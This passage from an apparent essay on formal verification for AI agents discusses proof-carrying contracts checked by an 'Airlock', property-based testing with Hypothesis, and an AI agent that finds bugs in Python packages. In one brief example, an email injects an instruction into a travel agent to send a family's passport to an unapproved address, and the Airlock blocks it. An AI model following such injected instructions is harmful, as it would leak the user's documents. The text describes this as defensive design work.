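In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose an alternative in which people state what must remain true and the agent has to prove that each action keeps it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the action. This is a detailed version of the gatekeeper that supporters of provably safe AI had proposed.

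In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. One of the family's conditions is a budget of 2,000 euros, which becomes an enforceable rule as follows:

| Stage | What the budget rule looks like | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees | The family and the agency |
| Formula | spent ≤ 2000 at every moment | The family and the agency |
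| Model of the booking tool | A booking's stated amount covers all its charges | Whoever provides the tool |
| Statement to prove | The formula holds whatever the booking tool replies | The Airlock |
| Proof | A short Lean proof about this booking | The agent |
| Enforcement | The Airlock makes the booking only if the proof is valid | The Airlock |

The agent has spent nothing so far and asks to book a room for 900 euros. If the hotel accepts, spending rises to 900, and if it refuses, spending stays at 0. The agent can prove that both outcomes are within the budget, so the Airlock makes the booking. If the second night also costs 900 euros and the agent requests a third at that price, it would have to prove that 2,700 is at most 2,000. No valid proof exists, so the Airlock rejects the request and returns an error. The agent can try again with a room that costs 200 euros or less, and nobody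 has to set a separate limit for each night.

The contract also allows only the designated consulate to receive the family's passport. In the example, the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to another address, and it tries to do so. The Airlock blocks the request because the agent can't prove that the address is allowed, so the Airlock doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold however the agent behaves, and provide a version of their proofs in Lean.

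The guarantee still depends on the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the models of the tools being correct. If a hotel charged a fee at the front desk that the booking tool had left out, the family could pay more than 2,000 euros without breaking the formal rule.

Some conditions are matters of judgement. The family wants a good hotel, so the contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model and prompt that both sides choose in advance. The proof shows that the model gave such a rating, but the family may still dislike the hotel. The agency's agent could also choose a partner hotel rated 7 over a cheaper one rated 9, because the contract doesn't forbid it.

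Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a contract can't correct mistakes in it. They suggest reviewed templates and reusable modules for common tasks such as payments, which would spread the work of specification over many users, as Microsoft did with its rules for device drivers. For a simple spending limit, a policy engine with a reliable running total would do much the same job more simply. Proof-carrying contracts should be more useful when an engine can't quickly decide whether an action is safe but an agent can prove that it is. The framework so far covers one agent under one contract.

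### Testing a property before proving it

Property-based testing is a smaller step, and Python developers can take it today. The developer writes a general condition, and a library called Hypothesis generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For a Python version of the payment service, the test might be:

```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers(0, 10))
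def test_approve(requests, spent):
    total = approve(requests, spent, limit=10)
    assert spent <= total <= 10
```

The last line requires the total to stay within the limit and at or above its starting value. If the service accepts negative amounts, Hypothesis should quickly find a failure and reduce it to a simple case, such as one request for −1 when the user has spent nothing. This is the false refund that the Dafny proof allowed. The developer still has to decide whether refunds are legitimate, but can no longer overlook the question. A passing test shows only that none of the generated inputs broke the condition.

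An AI agent can also propose the conditions. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues tested an agent that reads a package's code, comments and documentation, infers properties that should hold, and writes tests for them. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the fault is in the package or the test. One of the co-authors, Hatfield-Dodds, had previously criticised plans to verify AI systems formally.

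They ran the agent on more than 100 popular packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. Of the 50 they checked by hand, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. They then had Claude score all the reports. Among the highest-scoring reports, those figures were 86% and 81%. These results came from Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, so a current one would probably do better.

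One of the bugs was in NumPy, a numerical library that much AI software uses. A function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. The researchers reported five bugs to maintainers as a trial, each with a proposed fix. The maintainers of three packages, including NumPy, accepted the fixes.

The maintainers of another package, python-dateutil, rejected the report. The agent had found that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers said this was intended, because the function was converting between calendars. The agent had inferred the wrong specification, and only people who knew the code's purpose could tell. Maaz and colleagues make the same point about code that relies on unstated assumptions.

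### Six requirements for a usable tool

The evidence from users, companies and experiments with AI suggests six requirements for a tool that AI developers could use routinely:

| Requirement | A finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Work in Python and existing pipelines | Facebook's developers ignored Infer's nightly reports but fixed most of what it raised in code review |
| Answer within seconds | An experienced user called waits of more than 30 seconds "unbearable" |
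| Return counterexamples | Dafny users often could not tell a faulty program from a missing hint |
| State assumptions in plain words | The proofs of lean-zip assumed that Lean's runtime had no faults, and it had one |
| Repair proofs after changes | Broken proofs delayed updates to Amazon's authorization engine by up to 14 days |
| Make the specification the thing people review | Programmers recognised only 49% of incorrect postconditions |

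Property-based tests already work in Python and run in continuous integration, but proof tools are further behind. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) plan to translate Python, Rust and C++ into an intermediate language that looks like pseudocode. Lean would then show developers what remained to be proved, in a form they could connect to their own code. When they wrote the paper, Barrett and colleagues had a prototype for the intermediate language, but automatic translation from everyday programming languages was a long-term goal.

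Verified code also has to fit the programs that will use it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but few people adopted it. Its interface differs from OpenSSL's, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch.

Tests and checks of small models can often finish within seconds. Proofs about large programs usually can't, but developers may not need them to. A tool could run the tests and check a small model while a developer is editing, then have an AI agent work on the proof in the background. The parts for such a tool exist, but developers mostly have to assemble them themselves.

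Hypothesis and model checkers also return counterexamples. If an AI wrote the model, the tool has to reproduce each counterexample in the real program, because the steps may be possible only in the model. The add-on based on Cherny's method tries to do this. Failed proofs are harder to diagnose. AI can often explain why a proof failed, but a developer would need to check the explanation by running the example.

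The requirement to state assumptions is mostly unmet. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but not assumptions about the world outside the proof, such as that the model of a booking tool is accurate. Anthropic published the limitations of its no-crash proofs, and Ciliberto and colleagues want each assumption in a contract to have someone responsible for it. Both approaches depend on people noticing their own assumptions. A tool could at least keep the known assumptions next to the result and warn developers when a change breaks one, such as starting a second copy of a service that must run alone for the proof to hold.

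AI agents can already repair many proofs when the requirement stays the same. Formal models also need maintenance. The etcd project has a TLA+ model designed to be compared with the running code, but Antithesis found it out of date in November 2026. A tool should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the code changes. Nobody yet has several years of evidence on how well AI maintains proofs of a changing product.

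The final requirement is only partly met. Claimcheck restates specifications in plain language, and TiCoder prompts programmers with questions about concrete examples, but AI developers still lack an everyday review step that combines the two and shows how each code change alters what the proof guarantees. When the engineer changed payment requests to integers to allow refunds, such a step would have reported that the total could now go down and given a request for −50 as an example.
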